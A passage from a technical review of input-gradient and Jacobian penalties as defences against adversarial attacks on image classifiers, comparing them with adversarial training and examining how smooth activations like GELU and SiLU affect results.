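There are two reasons not to expect too much from this. First, the quotient underestimates the gradient norm if the loss bends downwards, and the penalty is zero if the loss rises and then falls back to its original value at distance h. Second, h is much smaller than the distance an attack can cover. Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than 170 times as far. The penalty does not directly constrain the loss between these distances.

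The central difference, which compares the losses at x + hd and x − hd, is more accurate but would lose the side effect, because the curvature term cancels out. The script *tulip.py*, a third-party version of the method, includes it as a disabled option. For the two-pixel network with h = 0.1, the central difference gives 5.49, much closer to the exact 5.

### Which norm, and the gradient of what

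Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared ℓ2 norm, Finlay and Oberman the squared ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* the plain ℓ1 norm. Dual norms explain which attacker each penalty corresponds to, but the choice of norm also affects training. The derivative of ‖g‖₂² with respect to g is 2g, so the penalty mainly reduces the largest entries of g and has almost no effect once g is small. The derivative of ‖g‖₁ is sign(g), which has the same magnitude for small and large entries. The plain ℓ1 penalty therefore stays equally strong until the entries reach zero, though its derivative jumps whenever an entry changes sign. Squaring the ℓ1 norm still treats all pixels equally, but the penalty weakens as the whole gradient shrinks.

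The value of λ means little without the exact formula. For the ℓ1 version, Finlay and Oberman set d to sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Their formula then gives ‖g‖₁²/N, not ‖g‖₁². This is at most ‖g‖₂², so the same λ gives a weaker penalty with the ℓ1 norm. Consistent with this, the clean error on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1 was 9.0% for the ℓ1 penalty and 20.3% for the ℓ2 penalty. The paper's objective and *tulip.py* multiply the squared norm by λ/2, but the paper's pseudocode multiplies it by λ.

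All of these penalties act on the gradient of the loss, which contains the prediction error as a factor. With any norm, the gradient can therefore shrink because the network has become more confident, even if it is no more robust. In the logistic example with margin 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10, doubling all the weights, including the constant b, reduces the ℓ1 norm of the gradient from 1.19 to 0.36. The decision boundary does not move, and the smallest successful attack is still 0.2.

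Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, avoid this factor by penalising the sum of the ℓ1 norms of each output's gradient. They trained three small networks on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.3. Raising λ from 0.1 to 50 increased robust accuracy from 23% to 45% for one network, from 14% to 30% for another, and from 3% to only 6% for the third. Clean accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the penalty was not enough by itself and added it to FGSM adversarial training. To save time, they penalised the gradient of the sum of the outputs in these combined runs, although the gradients of different classes can cancel in that sum. For one network, adding the penalty raised accuracy under FGSM from 95.5% to 97.3% at the best λ, but elsewhere it often made no difference. The evidence is weak because FGSM was the only attack.

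### Ross and Doshi-Velez on transferred attacks and readable gradients

For their 2017 tests, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, on greyscale images of house numbers from SVHN, and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts. They compared the penalty against no defence, FGSM adversarial training at ε = 0.3, and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first.

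They ran three attacks: FGSM, the targeted gradient sign method (TGSM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). TGSM takes sign steps like FGSM, but towards a wrong class that the attacker has chosen. JSMA changes only the few pixels that most increase the probability of the target class. For FGSM and TGSM, they generated adversarial examples against each network and tested them on all the others.

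On examples transferred from other networks, the penalised networks did best at large ε. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly ahead at ε up to 0.3, the value used in its training. Distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse. They had seemed robust to FGSM only because their gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the attack left the image unchanged. Examples made against any other network fooled them easily.

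The penalised networks were vulnerable when the attacker used their own gradients, and the examples made this way also fooled every other network. The paper's claim that the penalty gives at least as much robustness as adversarial training is therefore fair only for an attacker who has no access to the network, and the usual test today gives the attacker full access. The researchers also chose λ by the network's accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, which favours the penalty on that test. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against both direct FGSM attacks and examples from the undefended network.

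The more lasting finding is that JSMA and repeated TGSM attacks on a penalised network often turned a digit into something that resembled the target digit. Eleven people each labelled 30 attacked images without knowing the original class. For MNIST, they chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made against penalised networks, 2.0% for undefended networks and none for distilled ones. For SVHN, the shares were 46.3% for penalised networks, 40.0% for undefended and 1.7% for distilled. The study was small, and when it compared how often people found the mistakes of penalised and undefended networks unreasonable, the differences had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. It did not include adversarially trained networks.

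Ross and Doshi-Velez also reported that the input gradients of penalised networks looked smoother and made more sense as explanations of a prediction, though they made no quantitative claim about this. They saw only a slight improvement from adversarial training and suspected that the two defences work in different ways. Later measurements on ImageNet don't support this. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* correlated the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges in the image, on logarithmic scales. The correlation was −0.44 for an ordinary transformer and +0.57 for both a penalised and an adversarially trained one. Readable gradients therefore seem to accompany robustness in general, at least when the adversarial training uses more than one attack step.

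### How competitive the penalty was in 2019

Finlay and Oberman tested the penalty on larger networks and against stronger attacks. Besides PGD, they ran the Carlini–Wagner and LogBarrier attacks, which take the decision boundary into account, and the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients. In their abstract, they describe the penalty as "competitive with adversarial training".

On CIFAR-10, this holds only for small budgets. At 8/255, the error was 58.7% with the squared ℓ1 penalty and 46.0% with seven-step adversarial training. The paper describes the advantage of adversarial training as "about 5%", which seems inconsistent with the 12.7-percentage-point gap in its own results.

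The penalised network trained in 5.2 hours on one consumer GPU, compared with 12.1 hours for the adversarially trained network and 2.1 hours for an undefended one. A few months later, Wong and colleagues published a fast single-step method of adversarial training, which removed much of the penalty's speed advantage.

The penalty gave more robustness in the ℓ2 norm. The smallest successful perturbation averaged 0.81 for a network with a squared ℓ2 penalty and 0.74 for the best adversarially trained network. But the adversarially trained network had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, not ℓ2 ones. The penalised network also made more errors on clean images, 20.3% compared with 16.3%.

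The researchers did not compare the penalty with adversarial training on ImageNet, because adversarial training would have taken too long. Training a ResNet-50 on four GPUs took 34 hours with a squared ℓ2 penalty and 20 hours without it. They reported top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the correct class is not among the five highest scores.

| ImageNet network | Clean | ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 | ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 |
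| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.7% | 70.6% | 97.5% |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% |

The stronger penalty helps a lot at 2/255, though the network still fails on more than half of the images. At 8/255 it gives almost no protection, even by this lenient measure. This may be partly because the penalty uses the ℓ2 norm while the attack uses the ℓ∞ norm.

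A later CIFAR-10 result comes much closer to being competitive with adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, an 18-layer residual network with a plain ℓ1 penalty kept 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.1% for three-step adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.7% compared with 69.8%. However, the adversarially trained network was not a strong baseline, because the paper lists its training perturbation budget as 4/255, half the budget used in the test.

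## Why smooth activation functions make gradient penalties work better

In 2019, gradient penalties still produced much less robust models than adversarial training at the usual perturbation budgets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba closed most of the gap on ImageNet in 2024, using a plain ℓ1 penalty and only clean images. Their paper, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attributes much of the earlier shortfall to ReLU. The input gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly between nearby inputs, which makes a penalty on it hard to minimise.

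### How a penalty jumps in a ReLU network

The Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and changes abruptly at the border between two regions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* gives a formula for the change. Ignoring biases, the network acts within one region as a single matrix F. When one unit switches off, the matrix becomes

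F₁ = F − u vᵀ

where v holds the derivatives of the unit's input with respect to the pixels, and u holds the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the unit's output. The scores don't jump, because the unit's output is zero at the moment it switches. But the Jacobian loses all of u vᵀ at once, however small the change that switched the unit.

A change in the weights can also switch a unit on or off, and this switching makes training difficult. Suppose the penalty is the squared slope of a single ReLU unit's output with respect to a pixel value x, and the unit's input is z = 4x + b. The penalty is 16 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If z is 0.001, lowering b by 0.002 would remove the whole penalty. But the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent on this penalty does not change b.

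GELU and SiLU are two common activation functions without this problem:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)
SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both functions are close to ReLU when z is far from 0, but their slope changes gradually from about 0 to about 1. With GELU, the penalty in the example is 4 at z = 0, and its derivative with respect to b is 12.8. Gradient descent therefore lowers b, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces the penalty by about 1.2.

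In double backpropagation, this derivative comes from a term that contains the second derivative of the activation function. Etmann shows that this term vanishes for ReLU, so a penalty on the gradient of a class score has zero derivative with respect to every bias in the network. A penalty on the gradient of the loss still changes the biases, but these changes only make the network more confident and don't move a steep region away from the image.

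Etmann did not think the jumps would matter much in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch of images. The jumps for different images occur at different weights, so the average has many small jumps instead of one large one. In a toy network fitted to a sine curve, averaging over 256 inputs made the penalty look almost smooth. However, averaging doesn't restore the missing term, because backpropagation still gives the average of many step functions a derivative of zero, even though that average can look like a slope.

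### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with the objective

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ is 0.225. The training code divides pixel values by their standard deviation, σ, before they enter the network, so a budget of ε in pixel values is ε/σ in the network's units. The second term is thus the usual dual-norm penalty against an ℓ∞ attacker. Its weight relative to the clean loss is 1.5ε, so to first order it corresponds to adversarial training with a budget of 6/255, not 4/255.

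They applied this to Swin-B, a vision transformer that uses GELU. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and trained it for another 100 epochs. For comparison, they trained the same network with three-step PGD at 4/255, following the best published recipe. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
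| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty trails adversarial training by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The two smaller gaps probably understate its disadvantage somewhat, because the adversarially trained network was trained on attacks of 4/255. The researchers acknowledge that a network trained at a smaller budget might have done better against the weaker attacks.

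Single-step adversarial training has nearly the same objective as the gradient penalty when steps are small, but on this network, FGSM training with a random start suffered catastrophic overfitting during the 100 epochs. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network classified 52% of images correctly when attacked with FGSM but fewer than 10% when attacked with 100-step PGD. Even just before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust under ten-step PGD than the penalised network, which never collapsed.

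Very small gradients can also cause attacks to miss adversarial examples, so the researchers ran several checks. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack, except for the Square Attack, raised its success rate by only 0.02 points, and a larger version with more loss functions raised it by 0.08. With 100-step PGD, the penalised network was 63.6% accurate on adversarial examples made against the adversarially trained network, but 54% accurate on those made with its own gradients. Gradient masking would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. These checks, together with the gradient-free Square Attack in AutoAttack, make it unlikely that gradient masking explains the result.

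### ReLU, GELU and SiLU in the same network

The Swin-B result alone doesn't show that smoothness was responsible, because a transformer differs from older networks in many ways. The researchers therefore took a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network that uses ReLU, and made copies with GELU or SiLU instead. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned every version, including the ReLU one, for three epochs. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or with three-step PGD. They kept the batch-normalisation layers in evaluation mode to isolate the effect of the activation function.

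| Activation function | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

The penalty comes within three points of adversarial training with GELU or SiLU, but is almost 25 points behind with ReLU. The ReLU network also lost most of its clean accuracy, which suggests that the optimisation failed, not that small gradients don't protect a ReLU network.

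The experiment used only one penalty weight, set to compete with adversarial training at 4/255, so it doesn't show that every gradient penalty fails with ReLU. The ResNet-50 that Finlay and Oberman trained with a gradient penalty in 2019 kept most of its clean accuracy and became more robust to small attacks, though not to large ones. A gradient penalty can evidently work with ReLU, but perhaps not when it is strong enough to match adversarial training.

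### How much of the effect is smoothness?

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and one point under adversarial training. The researchers conclude that smoothness matters more than 20 times as much for the penalty. Smoothness can also help adversarial training a great deal, though they describe the earlier gains as small. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step attacks, and replacing ReLU with SiLU raised its accuracy under 200-step PGD at 4/255 from 33.0% to 42.3%. It is unclear why the gain was so much smaller in 2024, when the training used three attack steps and a pretrained network.

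To isolate the role of smoothness, Xie and colleagues also kept ReLU in the forward pass but computed gradients as if the network used a smooth approximation of it. Using the smooth gradients only for the attack added 1.5 points of robust accuracy, using them only for the weight updates added 2.8, and using them for both added 3.9. The network still computed the same function of its weights, so the gain came from better gradients during training. In another experiment, they used a smooth function that, like ReLU, is exactly zero for negative inputs. It reached 40.3% robust accuracy, so most of the benefit does not depend on the negative outputs of GELU and SiLU. These experiments support the explanation based on poor gradients, but only for adversarial training.

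In other results, smoother functions did not always work better. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that SiLU did significantly worse than ReLU under adversarial training, while GELU did slightly better. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) uses a gradient penalty to keep the slope of an image-judging network close to 1. The researchers warned that ReLU could make this penalty discontinuous in the weights, but their ReLU networks trained without trouble. Training failed with ELU, whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps at zero. Replacing ELU with a smoother function of almost the same shape fixed the problem. ReLU may have been good enough there because keeping a slope near 1 is probably easier than shrinking gradients a hundredfold.

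In the 2024 paper's own CIFAR-10 experiment, a strong ℓ1 penalty came within 2.5 points of adversarial training, and it may have done so without smooth activations. The experiment used PreActResNet-18, which normally has ReLU units, and its description doesn't mention replacing them.

No one seems to have independently replicated the ResNet-50 comparison, and later work on activation functions has mostly concerned adversarial training. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 51.4% with ReLU, 51.7% with GELU and 48.1% with SiLU. A version of SiLU that bends 14 times as sharply reached 54.8%. Robustness was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10,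 compared with 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, but the same range did best with two network sizes, two datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. It would be interesting to repeat the experiment with a gradient penalty, because the second derivative then enters the weight update directly and the best amount of bending could well be different.

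### Optimiser, warm-up and penalty weight

A smooth activation function alone did not make training stable. An ordinary Swin-B has an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892, compared with 37 for an adversarially trained one, so the penalty starts very large and shrinks quickly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found it extremely important to use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. They also used warm-up, starting with a very low learning rate and raising it over the first epochs. With a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate, accuracy crashed even in smooth networks, though they give no figures for this.

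The Swin-B training used a warm-up learning rate of 10⁻⁵, increased the penalty's weight gradually over the first five epochs, and halved the main learning rate of the adversarial training recipe. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) also reports cutting the learning rate when the gradient penalty was large, in proportion to the increase in the penalty's weight. Poor optimiser settings may therefore account for some of the disappointing results before 2024. They don't explain the ResNet-50 comparison, which used the same settings for all three activation functions, although ReLU might have needed different ones.

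Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the clean loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6 helped only a little. To first order, this raises the corresponding budget from 6/255 to about 9/255. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 51.6% to 52.5%, which closed only a fifth of the gap with adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

### Pointing the gradient at edges

The input gradients of robust networks tend to be largest at the edges of objects. To test whether this causes robustness or results from it, the researchers trained a network to have such gradients without penalising their size. At each step they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned high probability, and computed the gradient of that class's score with respect to the pixels. The training loss decreased as the cosine similarity between this gradient and a map of edge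 strength in the image increased. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so shrinking the gradient does not improve it.

The network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Penalising the norm gave 51.6% under AutoAttack, and ordinary training gave 0%.

The researchers take the result as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, which seems too strong. When they instead aligned the absolute values of the class gradient with the edges, training succeeded but the network did not become robust. Its gradients traced the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. Gradients that look like the image are therefore not enough to make a network robust. The paper also doesn't report the gradient norm of the edge-trained network, so the training may have worked partly by shrinking the gradient indirectly. A third version,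 which aligned the gradient of the loss, had made no progress after 27 epochs.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

On Swin-B, the accuracy gap between the penalty and adversarial training grows about threefold when the budget doubles from 1/255 to 2/255, and about fourfold when it doubles again to 4/255. A second-order term in the loss would grow fourfold with each doubling. The comparison is rough because accuracy is not loss, but it suggests that the penalised network's loss has more curvature than the adversarially trained network's somewhere within the budget.

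At the clean images, the penalised network and the adversarially trained one have the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, and nearly the same curvature. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian averages 0.79 in magnitude for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network has an average gradient norm of 28.7 and an average curvature of about a million. Penalising the gradient at clean images therefore also reduced the curvature there, without an explicit curvature term.

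The researchers attacked 1,000 images with five-step PGD, then measured the loss, gradient norm and curvature of the penalised and adversarially trained networks at points between each clean image and its attacked copy. Very close to the clean image, the penalised network had the lower loss. Further out, its gradient norm and curvature rose faster than those of the adversarially trained network, and its loss ended up higher. The researchers suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean images, so its loss becomes flat where training measures the gradient but less flat nearby.

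They also measured how far the loss is from linear. For each image they drew two random perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel, picked a random point between the two altered images, and squared the difference between the loss at that point and the value interpolated from the two ends. The adversarially trained network was the most nearly linear, with an average error of 0.0000082, compared with 0.0000186 for the penalised network and 0.00355 for the ordinary one. But the perturbations were random, and an attacker looks for the worst direction, so the measurements along the attack path are better evidence.

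If the flatness is too local, penalising the gradient at other points should help. Adding Gaussian noise to the images and training for ten more epochs raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%, which could be due to the longer training. The researchers also fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty at adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.5%, and its clean accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.6%. Since this network was already robust, the result doesn't show that moving the penalty would close the gap for a network trained on clean images.

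The penalty may also be partly wasted on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. On these images, the penalised network has many small gradients, which don't improve robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained network has mostly large ones. Adversarial training also produces many more near-zero gradients in the green channel than the penalty does. However, doubling the penalty on green did not reproduce adversarial training's advantage, and it slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

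## Penalising the Jacobian of all outputs

The input gradient combines the derivatives of all the class scores into one vector, whereas a Jacobian penalty penalises the derivatives of each score separately. Computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass per class, but a random estimate takes about as much computation as a gradient penalty. Early experiments suggested that the Jacobian penalty could rival adversarial training, but stronger attacks later showed a large gap between them.

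### One combination of derivatives, or all of them

Let z be the vector of class scores before the softmax, which researchers call logits. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

ℓ = −z_y + ln(Σₖ e^(zₖ))

The derivative of the loss ℓ with respect to zₖ is pₖ for a wrong class and pₖ − 1 for the correct one. The chain rule then gives the relation from the first section, ∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − y), where y is now the vector with a 1 at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, use this relation to interpret double backpropagation as a penalty on one projection of the Jacobian, with weights that depend on the network's prediction.

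The weights p − y add up to zero, so the gradient also equals

∇ℓ = Σ pₖ (Jₖ − J_y), summed over the wrong classes k

where Jₖ is the row of the Jacobian for class k. Each wrong class counts in proportion to its probability, and the terms can cancel. Suppose a network with three classes gives the correct class A a probability of 0.8 and gives B and C 0.1 each. The score of A doesn't depend on the pixels, while the rows for B and C are (25, 0) and (−25, 0). The input gradient is exactly zero, so a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce. Yet raising x₁ by 0.083 lifts B's score level with A's, and lowering it by 0.083 does the same for C. The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the sum of its squared entries, is 1,250.

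A Jacobian penalty can also be too strict. If all three rows were (25, 0), a change in x₁ would move every score by the same amount and leave the probabilities as they were. The squared norm would nevertheless be 1,875. (The cross-Lipschitz penalty avoids this by acting on differences between rows.)

Because p − y has length at most √2, the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm of J. A small Jacobian therefore guarantees a small gradient, but not the reverse. The loss gradient also shrinks merely because the network becomes confident, whereas the logit Jacobian does not. Varga and colleagues found that the gradient penalty needed more careful tuning than the Jacobian penalties, probably because it vanishes as the network fits its training images.

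### Logits or probabilities

The probabilities have a Jacobian too, and penalising it seems natural because they are the network's final output. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, give the relation between the two matrices:

J_prob = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

The factor in brackets goes to zero as one probability approaches 1. In the two-pixel network from the first section, which gives class A a probability of 3/4, the squared Frobenius norm is 44 for the logits and 5.6 for the probabilities. Raising the constant b until the probability reaches 0.99 leaves the logit value at 44 but reduces the probability value to 0.016. Part of this drop is justified, since the image is now about four times as far from the decision boundary. But the unsquared norm for the probabilities falls by a factor of 19,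 so a penalty on them loses most of its effect on confident images.

Varga and colleagues compared a Jacobian penalty on logits with one on probabilities, using 2,000 MNIST training digits. Test accuracy was 97.76% with the logit penalty and 97.63% with the probability penalty. They conclude that logits are the better choice, but the evidence is weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between the probability penalty and a randomised version of the logit penalty, which reached 97.79%. None of their experiments included an adversarial attack.

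### Average response and worst response

The Frobenius norm measures how much the scores respond on average. If every pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the squared change in the scores averages σ²‖J‖_F² to first order. The spectral norm, the largest singular value of J, measures the worst-case response. To first order, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε moves the score vector by at most ε times this norm.

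The spectral norm is therefore the more relevant of the two against an attacker. It lies between the Frobenius norm divided by √C and the Frobenius norm itself, where C is the number of classes. The two norms therefore differ by a factor of at most 3.2 with ten classes and at most 32 with 1,000. Varga and colleagues use the Frobenius norm as a stand-in for the spectral norm, but they warn that two penalties aren't equivalent just because their norms are within a constant factor of each other. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on weights also meet that condition, yet they produce very different networks.

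The SpectReg paper also says that even approximating the spectral norm is infeasible, which is too strong. Power iteration approximates it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and Jᵀ, though each round takes extra passes through the network. Despite its name, SpectReg estimates the Frobenius norm.

Neither norm closely matches an ℓ∞ attacker, whose effect on a score depends on the sum of the absolute derivatives in that score's row of J. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the sum of all the absolute entries of J can be up to 175 times its Frobenius norm. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, chose the Frobenius norm anyway because its square is the trace of JJᵀ, which is easy to estimate.

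### One random vector instead of one pass per class

A backward pass takes a vector v with one entry per output and returns Jᵀv. If v has a 1 for one class and zeros elsewhere, the result is that class's row of the Jacobian. The exact Frobenius norm therefore needs C backward passes, one per class, which is ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Training has to differentiate each of them again with respect to the network's weights.

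Hoffman and colleagues replace these with a single pass from a random v of length one. Every direction in the C-dimensional space of scores is equally likely. Flipping the sign of one coordinate doesn't change the distribution, so the product of two different coordinates averages zero. The squares of the C coordinates all have the same average and always add up to 1, so each averages 1/C. In matrix form, E[vvᵀ] = I/C, which gives

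E‖Jᵀv‖² = E[vᵀJJᵀv] = Tr(JJᵀ E[vvᵀ]) = ‖J‖_F² / C

Multiplying ‖Jᵀv‖² by C therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm. Varga and colleagues had published essentially the same estimator two years earlier, as Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge.

Hoffman and colleagues include the factor C in their derivation and algorithm but omit it from their equation 8, which states the estimate for several random vectors. Noack and colleagues repeat the formula without it. With the same penalty weight λ, a program that used this formula would apply a penalty 10 times too weak on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet. If the coordinates of v are instead independent standard normal numbers, E[vvᵀ] = I and the estimate needs no correction, but it is noisier because the length of v also varies.

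Take a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), whose true squared norm is 10. A random unit vector in two dimensions is (cos θ, sin θ), so Jᵀv is (3 cos θ, sin θ), and the estimate is

2 · (9 cos²θ + sin²θ) = 10 + 8 cos 2θ

The estimate is 18 when v points along the first score, 2 when v points along the second, and 10 halfway between. Its average over all angles is 10, the true value, but its standard deviation is 5.7, more than half of that, so a single estimate for a single image is imprecise.

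Training needs only the average over a batch, however. If 100 images each have their own random vector and similar Jacobians, their errors are independent and largely cancel, so the relative error of the average is a tenth of that for one image, or about 6% in the example. Hoffman and colleagues prove that, for any network, the variance of a single estimate divided by the square of its mean is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). With ten classes, this limits the relative error to 122% for one image and about 12% for a batch of 100 images with similar norms. The limit for one image barely grows with more classes and never exceeds 141%. The error is largest when all rows of J are multiples of one vector, and it is zero when J has C equal singular values.

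This cancellation requires a separate random vector for each image. The short program in Varga and colleagues' paper draws one vector for the whole batch, so the errors can all point the same way at one step and average out only over many steps.

The variance limit applies to the value of the penalty, but the optimiser uses the penalty's derivative with respect to the weights. This derivative is also unbiased, but the limit doesn't bound its noise. The best evidence is an experiment in which Hoffman and colleagues trained MNIST networks with the exact norm, with three random vectors and with one, using batches of 100. Test accuracy and the final size of the Jacobian were nearly identical in all three cases.

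On a small MNIST network, training with one random vector took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest observed overhead was a factor of about two, for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, which is close to the overhead of an input-gradient penalty. Etmann's count for penalties on class scores would imply a factor of about 2.5, but it excludes weight gradients, which may explain part of the difference.

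### Effects away from the training images

A penalty at the training images could in principle produce a network that is flat at each image and steep in between. Varga and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, fitting a network to 100 noisy points from a sine curve. The penalty made the whole curve smoother, and at the best weight it reduced the error on new points to about a tenth of its value without the penalty. Gradient descent with the penalty didn't find a curve with flat steps at the training points, although the network could represent one. It learned such a curve when the researchers added a second point with the same value right next to each original point.

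This is reassuring only for one dimension, where 100 points leave few gaps. Images have far more room between them. The ImageNet transformer in the previous section became flatter at clean images than a short distance away, although its penalty was on the loss gradient instead of the Jacobian.

Neither kind of penalty gave higher accuracy in every test. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the randomised Jacobian penalty raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, and the gradient penalty raised it to 57.5%. With the full training set and data augmentation, the best result was 93.7% with the Jacobian penalty, the same as without a penalty, and 94.1% with the gradient penalty, based on one run per setting.

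### Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida's robustness tests

Hoffman and colleagues first checked that the penalty shrinks the Jacobian without lowering clean accuracy much. They compared it with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The CIFAR-10 figures are for a small convolutional network.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ‖J‖_F | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ‖J‖_F |
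| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty cut the Jacobian's norm by a factor of about 30 on both datasets. Dropout gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the largest Jacobian, so a smaller Jacobian doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy on clean images.

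They then attacked the MNIST networks with PGD, in steps of 1/255 up to a total of 32/255 per pixel, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. They report the results as curves, without accuracy figures. Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty alone were more robust than those trained with their version of adversarial training, and networks trained with both were more robust still.

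That comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarial training used FGSM with a budget drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, while the PGD test allowed perturbations more than 12 times that maximum. The MNIST result therefore shows that the penalty outperforms a weak form of adversarial training.

For CIFAR-10, Hoffman and colleagues reused the penalty weight from MNIST and tested both the small network and ResNet-18. The penalty again helped against random noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under PGD, results were mixed for models trained with both the penalty and adversarial examples once the attack had reduced accuracy substantially. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that PGD overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and that the penalty changes the loss surface that the attack follows.

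The ImageNet tests were preliminary, with one ResNet-18 for each of three penalty weights and no adversarial training for comparison. The penalised networks were more robust to PGD attacks of up to 16/255 and to the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not visibly more robust to random noise. This is odd, because the Frobenius norm measures the average response to small random noise. The researchers hypothesise that the ordinary network already coped well with noise.

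The attacks were stronger than the FGSM tests common in earlier work, but still too weak to establish how robust the networks were. On ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some images even at large distances, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not tuned it carefully. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should eventually succeed, so these failures probably mean that the search got stuck and that the networks were less robust than they appeared.

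### Forty steps of PGD

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, also proposed a penalty on the logit Jacobian as a defence. According to Noack and colleagues, it uses the Frobenius norm rather than its square, so the penalty still has a strong effect when the Jacobian is already small.

Noack and colleagues put the Jacobian penalty to a harder test, estimating it with one random projection vector. They trained a wide residual network with 36.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at two penalty strengths and compared it with seven-step PGD training at two ℓ2 budgets. They attacked every network with 40 steps of PGD and averaged the results over three random restarts.

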